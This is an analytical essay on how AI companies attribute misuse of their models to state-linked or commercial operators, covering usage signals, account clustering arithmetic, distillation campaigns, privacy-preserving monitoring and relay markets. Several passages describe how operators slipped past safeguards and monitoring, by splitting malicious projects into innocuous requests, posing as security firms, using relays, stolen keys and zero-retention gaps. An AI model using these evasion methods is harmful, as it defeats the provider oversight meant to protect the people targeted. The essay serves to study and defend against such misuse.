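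Human investigators combine this evidence and check it against public records, social media and other companies' data. They can recognise an institution's jargon or find an official's name on a ministry website. But they are slow, and they mostly look at what classifiers, metadata or tips have already flagged.

### Content, rhythm, language and self-disclosure

A customer's requests include its targets, its tasks and the documents it wants. One operation in China compiled files on Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These groups have little in common except that they all concern the Chinese offices in charge of religion. The files also recorded each person's exploitable weaknesses, using a term from the Communist Party's United Front Work Department.

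A scholar of Chinese religious policy might follow the same people and quote the same jargon. The invented Lisbon analyst, who compiles files on exiles for a security ministry, could produce files much like those of a charity that protects exiles. The details each customer asks for can help tell them apart. A charity needs to know who has threatened an exile, but has less reason to ask which relatives still live where the police can reach them.

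The rhythm of usage includes working hours, holidays and volume. A user who works office hours in Beijing time and goes quiet for China's National Day holiday probably follows a Chinese office calendar, but so do employees of many private firms. Singapore, Taipei and Perth are also on Beijing time. One operation processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day, which Anthropic took as a sign of bureaucratic work, but a commercial press-monitoring agency would produce a similar pattern. Automation weakens the evidence further, since a scheduled program can run at any hour.

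Language is most useful as evidence when it conflicts with the customer's claimed identity. The user who wrote about African politics mostly gave instructions in English, but sometimes pasted in Russian ones and said they came from a manager. Vocabulary can also suggest an employer. One Chinese operation told Claude to change "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", the term Chinese officials use. But emigrants and translators switch languages for innocent reasons, and a reporter at a Chinese newspaper may have to follow the same rules about Taiwan.

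Users also reveal things about themselves. One person said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and another gave their job as procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Such statements may be boasts, fiction or lies. A user in China drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Several operators told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government, but a novelist might give the same instruction. A passing remark that investigators can check is better evidence. Anthropic used public sources and account data to link one Iranian operation to a director-level official at a state propaganda institution.

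Several weak signals make a strong case only if they are independent of each other. Writing in Chinese, working Beijing hours and asking about Chinese politics are weak evidence of state work even in combination, because all three would be normal for an ordinary person in China. Using an internal government template is stronger evidence, because few people outside the government would have a reason to use one.

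### GTG-20006: targets that fit an intelligence service

Anthropic labels the groups it tracks with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". GTG-20006 is the suspected Russian espionage group whose work matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". Neither fact is strong evidence of state work on its own, since many criminals speak Russian and anyone can choose a handle.

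The group's choice of targets is a stronger sign of state work. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, and think tanks. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and companies that make military drones or their parts. It spent several days studying a stolen drone vision system, and identified its suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

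A criminal or a commercial rival might want the drone technology, but neither would have an obvious use for the private conversations of former Ukrainian officials. Anthropic describes no ransom demand or attempt to sell the material. Some targets are weaker evidence of state work, such as a North African technology authority from which the group took more than 300,000 national identity records. Criminals could sell those records, although intelligence services collect them too.

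Outside evidence supports the attribution. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on a method of theft that Anthropic also saw the group use. Two companies with different data on the same activity are less likely to make the same mistake, but their agreement is weaker evidence if either relied on the other's conclusions or both relied on the same public reports.

### GTG-10007: state interests and two students

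The evidence about GTG-10007 is more mixed. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in the province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin.

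The group's interests looked like those of a state. It examined the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and ran 13 automated agents that collected public material on a schedule. The agents gathered US military and government documents, including contract notices, and another program summarised and scored the results in the style of intelligence reports. The group also saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions. Such records can also help a provider's investigators, because they show in one place what scattered requests were for.

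But all of the operators' hands-on intrusions targeted victims inside China. A foreign intelligence operation would not normally do that, though students practising their skills or criminals looking for data might. The group may have been working for a contractor, hoping to sell what it found, or building a portfolio for employers. Anthropic does not name an agency that gave the group orders. The content of the group's work is therefore better evidence of a link to Chinese state interests than of direction by the Chinese state.

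Working hours would have been a poor guide here, because parts of the operation ran while its owners were away. The students' biographies point to people and possible employers, but a job interview at a security company is not evidence of government work. Anthropic does not explain how it learned these details.

### The official who wanted his reports edited

OpenAI's February 2026 case began with one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

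The names and numbers in this and other reports revealed that the user was doing state work. The reports described "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, involving 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams elsewhere. A classifier that looked only at the task might have missed this, because editing an office report is an ordinary request.

An official could have exaggerated the report to superiors, or a fantasist could have invented it, so OpenAI looked for traces of the campaign outside ChatGPT. The report mentioned an unusual Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and investigators found a small number of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. The posts carried memes on themes from the report, and several of the accounts were created in the same weeks. In another prompt, the user used the phrase "pro-Japan exhibition hall"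 to describe a website that attacked dissidents. The same phrase appeared on a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network that Meta had attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

Rare details like these are much stronger evidence than language or working hours, because an outsider would be unlikely to know them. The reports also described failures, which someone inventing a success would probably have left out. Social media companies had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, and fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

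The user also described police work inside China and forged American court documents, which OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out from public posts. The hashtag is evidence that the Takaichi campaign took place, but it doesn't show how large the nationwide effort was.

### Why skill no longer points to a state

Anthropic's cases show how much AI has weakened the assumption that a large, technically demanding campaign has a state behind it. The lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Criminals, the hacktivist and the Russian espionage group all used AI agents in similar ways, and anyone can download software that provides much of the structure needed to do this. In GTG-10007, a group that included undergraduates found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month.

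State work doesn't always require much technical skill. The Chinese officials who used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents needed little, so a provider that looked only for sophisticated hacking would miss them.

Anthropic does not apply its own conclusion consistently. In the same publication, it credits a Chinese user researching microwave weapons with "state-grade tradecraft" because of the breadth and sophistication of the research. The evidence included rankings of sources by credibility, formal methods of analysis and appendices of about 45 pages. A capable model can help almost anyone produce such documents. The intended readers are better evidence, since the briefings were meant for restricted circulation among senior party, military or security officials.

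Some resources are still hard to get without a government's help. For instance, a municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database. Contractors may have such access too, but an ordinary student or freelancer usually won't. Official access, orders from officials and reports to them are now better evidence of state backing than the quality of the code.

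Anthropic's selection of notable cases shows that some people with no known state support can now do work that investigators once associated with states, so skill is unreliable evidence about a particular customer. Because the cases were chosen for being notable, they cannot show how skilled most state hackers are compared with most criminals.

### Harmless pieces and missing records

A customer can hide a prohibited project by splitting it into requests that each look harmless. An Iranian operator spread the development of surveillance tools over free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and divided them among smaller sessions.

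The Moscow procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which any purchasing department might need. The purpose became clear from briefings in which the manager told a director how to get goods past European trade controls. If the manager had used another company's model for those briefings, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

A provider has to keep a customer's interactions to connect them. OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content left out. Until recently, its safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). They could catch an openly dangerous request, but not a project whose purpose became clear only over a week of interactions.

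Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the same reason for the 30-day retention rule that the company introduced in June 2026 for Fable and Mythos models: classifiers can detect state espionage only by looking across many requests. Even a 30-day record may be too short to catch an operator who asks for one piece of a project every few weeks, unless something leads the provider to keep the earlier pieces.

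The rule also left out most of the models that state-backed customers had been using. Anthropic confirmed that customers eligible for zero retention could keep it on earlier Claude models, and nearly all the misuse in its September cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Those cases cannot show how much state work goes on without retained data, because Anthropic is much less likely to discover such work.

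Cloud marketplaces can create another gap in the usage records. Anthropic says that when customers use the newer models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company. But AWS requires Bedrock customers who want Fable 5 to accept a setting that lets AWS share data with the model's maker. Unless the cloud company passes the data on, an operator who uses both a marketplace and Claude's own website may look like two unrelated customers. If the operator is using a stolen API key, the records point to the key's owner instead.

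Customers can also move part of a job to a model on their own machines. The Chinese law enforcement user reported that teams in the province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI saw the paperwork, but the posts it found online did not appear to come from its models.

### The privacy of the conversations

The objection to this monitoring is that it exposes many innocent people's conversations to find a few state-backed customers. People share medical histories, legal advice and unpublished research with AI models. A dissident might describe a source to the same model that a security ministry uses to look for dissidents. Stored conversations can also leak, or a government can demand them.

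Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that privacy requirements also kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models covered by the 30-day rule. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of these models.

Anthropic's first answer was to limit who could read the stored text. By default no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These controls reduce casual snooping, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to apply them properly.

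In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that relies less on trust. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software searches related conversations for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversations in an appeal.

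Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out a similar design in September. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software analyses them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The customer's own staff review the flags, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the text. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention, which meant giving up the record it had called necessary for finding espionage.

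Both designs protect privacy better than keeping readable conversations at the provider, and they suit a bank that wants to know whether a thief or a rogue employee is using its account. They are less suited to catching a customer that works for a state. An alert sent to that customer would warn the people under suspicion, and they could refuse to hand over the conversations. OpenAI at least receives a signal it can act on, but without the text its investigators would be unlikely to find a rare hashtag or an official's job title.

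OpenAI can withdraw zero retention on particular models from a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, and its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. But OpenAI must first tell the customer in writing, which gives a state-backed customer time to stop or move elsewhere. Providers that offer this much privacy therefore need to know more about a customer before granting it, because they can learn less afterwards.

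## Linking accounts to one operator and naming it

When a provider bans one suspicious account, the operator's other accounts may keep running. Investigators therefore look for links between accounts to identify account clusters, which are sets of accounts they believe one operator runs. Anthropic says it tries to trace the accounts behind illicit distillation to a specific organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

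### What links two accounts

A shared payment card is one of the most useful links between accounts. Payment processors can give a seller a fixed code for each card, so the seller can compare cards without storing their numbers. But relatives and colleagues also share cards, and criminals may sell one stolen card to several buyers. Virtual cards make the comparison less useful, because one bank account can have many card numbers.

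Two accounts that use the same network address within minutes of each other may belong to one person, or to two students on a university network. Mobile operators and VPNs also put many strangers behind one address. Residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary homes, can instead make one operator appear to be in thousands of places.

A device's combination of browser version, screen size, language and installed fonts can help identify its operator. If two accounts share a rare combination, that suggests a single machine, but a common combination is weaker evidence because the accounts may be on different machines, such as two of 500 identical laptops bought by one employer.

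Sign-up patterns can reveal accounts opened in bulk, such as a hundred accounts created within an hour with random email addresses. Anthropic found a similarly random email address on an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had been created shortly before it was used, and its logins came through proxies also used by a banned account farm. These signals correctly identified the infrastructure but not the user, because the account belonged to a relay service with many customers.

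A prompt template is a block of instructions that a program reuses in every request, changing only the details. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a request, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations aimed at the same narrow ability arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

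### The arithmetic of a link

Investigators can combine these signals using odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that two accounts share an operator are 1 to 100,000 before anyone looks at the evidence. Investigators then multiply those odds by each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears when two accounts share an operator divided by how often it appears when they do not.

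If half of all pairs with a common operator share a card, but only one in 10,000 other pairs does, a shared card has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.0001, or 5,000. Suppose also that matching working hours have a ratio of 3, and that a private template, which the investigators have found nowhere else, has a ratio of 200. The calculation is then:

1/100,000 × 5,000 × 3 × 200 = 30

The odds are 30 to 1 that the accounts share an operator, which is a probability of 30 ÷ (30 + 1), or about 97 percent.

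| Evidence so far | Latest ratio | Odds of a shared operator | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Shared card | 5,000 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Card and matching hours | 3 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
| Card, hours and a private template | 200 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| Card, hours and a public template | 2 | 3 to 10 | 23% |

A shared card alone leaves the probability of a common operator at 5 percent, because pairs of strangers vastly outnumber pairs with the same operator. The higher estimate here depends on the template. If investigators find it on a public website, where thousands of people could have copied it, its ratio might be only 2, which would lower the probability to 23 percent. They should search for the template before relying on it.

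The lack of a shared signal is also evidence. In this example, half of the pairs with a common operator use different cards, as do almost all other pairs. Finding different cards therefore roughly halves the odds that two accounts have a common operator, which is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

### Why dependent signals must not be multiplied

Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one measures what a signal adds to the evidence they have already counted. Suppose the two accounts with the public template, which share a card, also have the same billing postcode. Accounts that share a card nearly always have the same billing postcode, whether or not they share an operator. Once investigators have counted the card, the postcode's ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability stays at about 23 percent. If they instead used the ratio for two randomly chosen accounts,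 which might be 100, they would wrongly raise the odds from 0.3 to 30, a probability of 97 percent.

A relay service can produce many dependent signals at once, because its software may open accounts in the same way, send traffic through the same addresses and add the same text to every request. These signals are good evidence that two accounts belong to the relay, but poor evidence that one customer uses both.

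Investigators can also count a signal twice if they used it to select which accounts to compare. If they chose a pair because both accounts used the same network address, the starting odds should already reflect that match, so they should not raise the odds again because of it.

The chance of a wrong link rises as a cluster grows. If ten links each have a 97 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26 percent. One wrong link can pull a whole group of innocent accounts into a cluster. Investigators can reduce this risk by requiring each account to have several links to the cluster, instead of joining account A to B by a shared card and B to C by a shared address.

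A provider can only estimate the ratios from clusters it has already found, and the operators of those clusters may have been more careless than the operators it missed. The arithmetic is still useful because a shared card seems like much stronger evidence than it is.

### Three labs and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic has used account clustering to investigate distillation. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed each campaign to its lab with "high confidence", citing network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a request's text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

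Anthropic's evidence on DeepSeek shows how linking accounts differs from naming their operator. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, which Anthropic took as a sign of load balancing (spreading work across accounts so that none carries too much). These signals suggest a common operator but do not identify it. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

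Anthropic identified Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts used several routes to Claude, which had made them harder to recognise as one operation.

Anthropic compared the timing of the activity it attributed to MiniMax with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That suggests central control, though many legitimate customers also switch quickly. A match with one company's product schedule is better evidence of who ran the campaign, but Anthropic did not publish the dates it compared.

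### Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi

Anthropic alleged the largest campaign in a June 2026 letter, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). Anthropic sent the letter to senators and White House officials and put the number of fraudulent accounts at nearly 25,000 (*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, The Next Web).

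In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It described two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 850 each.

The June and September counts cover overlapping periods but are hard to compare. Anthropic did not give the size of the second pool or explain how the pools related to the 25,000 accounts in its letter. The larger number of exchanges could mean that the campaign grew, that investigators found more of it, or both.

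Anthropic also accused Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, and Xiaomi, the phone and electronics maker that develops the MiMo models. The table shows how the published evidence differs between the three companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Accounts reported | Exchanges | What Anthropic published that points to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first pool | Over 151 million | Use of Claude's answers to train Alibaba's Qwen models, and of Claude to build its internal systems |
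| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 273 during a ten-day period | Over 3.4 million | Use of Claude in preparing training data for Zhipu's GLM models, and its employees' reasons for switching models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Conversations between MiMo models and their users, and the end of a free trial of MiMo |

The evidence about Xiaomi is the easiest to assess. The requests contained whole conversations between users and Xiaomi's MiMo, and few other organisations would have had large numbers of these. Most of the activity also began just as a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending, when Xiaomi would have had a fresh supply. But many of the conversations had passed through outside services that route requests to different models. Anthropic reports elsewhere that some intermediaries save and sell conversations, so a data buyer could in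 principle have had the same material. Anthropic does not say how it ruled this out.

Anthropic mostly describes what Alibaba and Zhipu did with Claude, not how it identified them. Unpublished Qwen code in the requests, for instance, would be strong evidence that they came from Alibaba, but Anthropic does not say whether there was any. It reports that Zhipu's employees switched to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Investigators could hardly have known this without reading something the employees wrote, but Anthropic does not explain how it knew who they were. It again claims high confidence but gives outsiders less to check than it did in February, although the Alibaba campaign was much larger.

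The second Alibaba pool also shows that a cluster of accounts can serve more than one customer. Some of its accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. Assigning every request in the pool to Alibaba would have blamed the company for its competitors' traffic, so Anthropic had to separate the requests by their content or metadata after linking the accounts.

### Outside support, and the companies' replies

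On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it named Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, but not Xiaomi.

The advisory supports Anthropic's attributions, but the two are not fully independent because Anthropic shares evidence with the authorities. The agencies apparently had other evidence too, since they accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also reported more attempts to copy Google's models, which supports the claim that this kind of copying is increasing, but not that any particular company is responsible.

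None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June either (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). After the September accusations, Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* included a denial from China's foreign ministry but no reply from Alibaba or Xiaomi. Silence is not an admission, since a company may have legal or political reasons not to comment.

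In Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson calls the US allegations groundless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

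These replies are mostly about whether distillation is wrong and why Americans object to it, and they offer no other explanation of who controlled the accounts. But they are right that Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, which is a good reason to want more of the evidence made public. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites their campaigns as a reason for US export controls on advanced chips.

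### From a company to its government

Identifying a company does not show that it acted for its government. Public accounts of distillation often blur this distinction. In April 2026, a White House memo accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of copying American models, according to PC Gamer. Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the accused "China-backed actors", which implies state support, although the memo's phrase describes only where they are based.

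The September advisory was more careful, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the summary in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' position was that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. A government can know about and welcome what a company is doing without directing or helping it. Tacit encouragement comes closer to state support than awareness does, but most governments encourage their technology companies in some way.

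The companies also had an obvious commercial motive. The campaigns targeted abilities such as writing software and carrying out long tasks, which customers pay for. Alibaba would want its models to have these abilities even if no official had mentioned them. Better evidence of state direction would be an official's instructions, a state contract that paid for the copying, or progress reports to a ministry.

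Investigators can distinguish linking accounts to a company from linking them to a state by giving each judgement a separate confidence level. In US intelligence work, high confidence generally means good information from several sources supports the judgement. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible but lacks enough corroboration, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or questionable. These levels describe the quality of the evidence, so even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong.

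Uncertainty grows with each step from linking accounts to naming the state behind them. Suppose investigators estimate a 97 percent chance that a set of accounts has one operator. If it does, they estimate an 80 percent chance that the operator is a particular company. If it is that company, they estimate a 50 percent chance that it was working for a government. Because each estimate is conditional on the previous judgement being correct, the chance that all three are right is 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 39 percent. If a report says only "high confidence", readers may think the phrase covers all three judgements.

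### GTG-1002 and its critics

The best-known dispute over an AI company's attribution of activity to a state concerns GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The operators used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them. Over ten days, its investigators banned accounts as they found them and notified some of the affected organisations.

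In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining why. It also contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. According to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have targeted them.

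The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont questioned the novelty of the findings, saying that the attackers had used ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. He also criticised the report for omitting indicators and said it contained nothing defenders could act on. In a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he suggested that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being "called out". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how much the AI had contributed and how often people had to step in.

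Other critics objected to the attribution itself. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quoted an exchange in which someone gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any evidence of Chinese state sponsorship. Claude said it contained none. A chatbot's answer is not proof, but anyone can confirm this one by reading the report.

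Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the missing reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

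The working pattern is the weakest part of this case. The hours, weekends and holiday are dependent signals, because any office job in China would produce all three. A foreign group could also imitate them to look Chinese.

The overlap with known groups could be much stronger evidence, depending on what overlapped. A server that only one state group had ever controlled would be hard to explain any other way. A widely available tool would be weaker evidence because many groups could use it, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Klein did not give details, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of overlap Anthropic found.

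The targets fit an intelligence service, but banks and technology companies also attract criminals. Anthropic saw signs that the operators passed their access to other teams after breaking in. A state service with specialised units might work this way, but so might criminals who sell access. Anthropic does not discuss these alternatives in its published material.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where investigators were likely to notice them, when they had private models of their own. She suggested that they wanted attention, perhaps to send a message to Washington. Her theory offers a different motive but still assumes that the Chinese state was behind the group. Anthropic later found a suspected Russian espionage group using Claude too, which makes the hackers' choice of model look less strange. The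 operators of GTG-1002 also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies, which suggests that they wanted to stay unnoticed at least long enough to finish the operation.

### How much evidence to publish

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had agreements to exchange such information. He said the company did not want to share them with the public and that he could not reveal everything that pointed to China. CyberScoop did not report a fuller explanation.

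Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some evidence. If it published the server or habit that identified the group, the operators could change it and become harder to find. Some evidence may come from victims or other companies that did not agree to its release. Publishing customer conversations can also expose people who did nothing wrong.

Despite those reasons, a provider can still publish some evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and app names linked to the operators of the fraudulent dating apps, and gave more sensitive details privately to Apple and Google. A provider can also describe the kinds of evidence it has, as Klein did, and list the alternatives it considered. Companies that receive the private details can compare them with their own records and say publicly whether they agree.

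Until somebody does this for GTG-1002, more cautious wording fits the public evidence better. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, attributes the operation to "a likely China nexus espionage actor". A "nexus" is a link, so the phrase leaves open whether the hackers were officials, contractors or a group with looser ties to the state.

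## Customers hidden behind resellers, relay services and stolen keys

Linking accounts to one operator identifies the customer only if the operator is also the person using the model. Relay services, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, run the accounts, but their customers write the requests.

In a 2026 investigation for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, examined the market for relay services, also called transfer stations. A buyer pays the relay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and points a program such as Claude Code at the relay's server. Transfer stations exist to get around the model makers' restrictions, whereas legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter pass developers' requests to models under agreements with the makers.

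### Suppliers, operators and buyers

Most people in this market run only one or two parts of it. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them. Other suppliers sell foreign phone numbers, payment cards and, when a provider asks for a document, forged or lent identities. The relay operator spreads requests across the accounts and replaces any that the provider bans. The operator's customers include developers, companies, makers of apps built on Claude, and smaller resellers. A ban therefore leaves the suppliers and customers in place, and Qian says a new relay can be running within hours.

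The market is large. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000, according to Markovic (2026) of the news site Help Net Security. Nearly all of the 10,867 ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program's public page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access to models and seven that sell internet connections routed through ordinary homes. There may be fewer businesses than servers, since one business may run many servers and a few colleagues may run one to share a subscription.

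Most buyers seem to be ordinary developers, students and researchers who want better tools than they can get at home, or want them for less. The evidence for this is Qian's informal conversations and how openly the trade operates, rather than a survey. In June 2026 China Newsweek described a flood of adverts on short-video sites that promoted running a relay as a side business. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. It found 17 relay services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China where access is restricted.

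Anthropic says that state-linked researchers doing work with possible military uses also routinely reach Claude through relays. SOCRadar, a security company, lists two popular relay programs that the threat-intelligence firm Mandiant has linked to the hacking group UNC5673. Mandiant uses "UNC" for groups it has not yet categorised, so the label does not show whether the group works for a state.

### Why access costs so little

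Relays usually charge 70 to 90 percent less than the provider. Operators collect free credits for new accounts, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit educational or corporate discounts. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several users, because a $200 monthly plan allows far more use than $200 would buy at API prices. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost an operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how common these accounts are.

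Okta, a login security company, examined Poison Claude, a relay that openly explained its prices. The relay pools accounts that come with promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new cloud customers in July 2026, and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price. An exposed status page showed 872 active users. If those accounts reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, as Okta thinks is likely, Anthropic sees very little of what their users do.

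Relays can also sell their customers' conversations. A record of an AI agent solving a real programming problem is useful for training another model, and several Chinese developers have said that relays make their real profit from selling these records. Qian could not verify how systematically relays do this.

### What the buyers receive

A relay can also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Three audits in 2026 looked for such swaps. Zhang and colleagues, from the German research centre CISPA, sent a fixed set of questions to three of the 17 services in their study and compared the answers with those of known models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested relays with questions about obscure facts that the genuine model always answers the same way, even if wrongly. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy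 of relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with that of the official services.

| Audit | What the researchers tested | How many did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 model offers at three services | 11 |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 model offers on six platforms | 7 |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays | 7 of the 10 cheap ones, 2 of the 10 others |

In the most quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of MedQA's medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37 percent through the three services. Qian, who says that CISPA audited all 17 services, cites this as evidence of swapping. But the identity test recognised the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so altered settings or instructions may explain the drop. The evidence of swapping is better for GPT-5, whose answers at two services most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese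 model. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the one on sale. A seller trying to save money would not choose such a model, so some of these four may be errors in the test.

Wu and colleagues retested 35 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days after the first test, and seven had gained or lost a flag. A relay that passes once may therefore fail later. The researchers left out relays that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, so their sample misses much of the Chinese market.

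Swapping models also distorts the provider's evidence. If a relay sends half of a customer's requests to another developer's cheaper model, Anthropic sees only the other half. A relay may also add its own text to requests. Five relays in Wu and colleagues' audit reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) than the official service did for the same request. The relays had either inserted hidden instructions or inflated the count. An investigator could mistake inserted instructions for the customer's own words.

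### One customer or many

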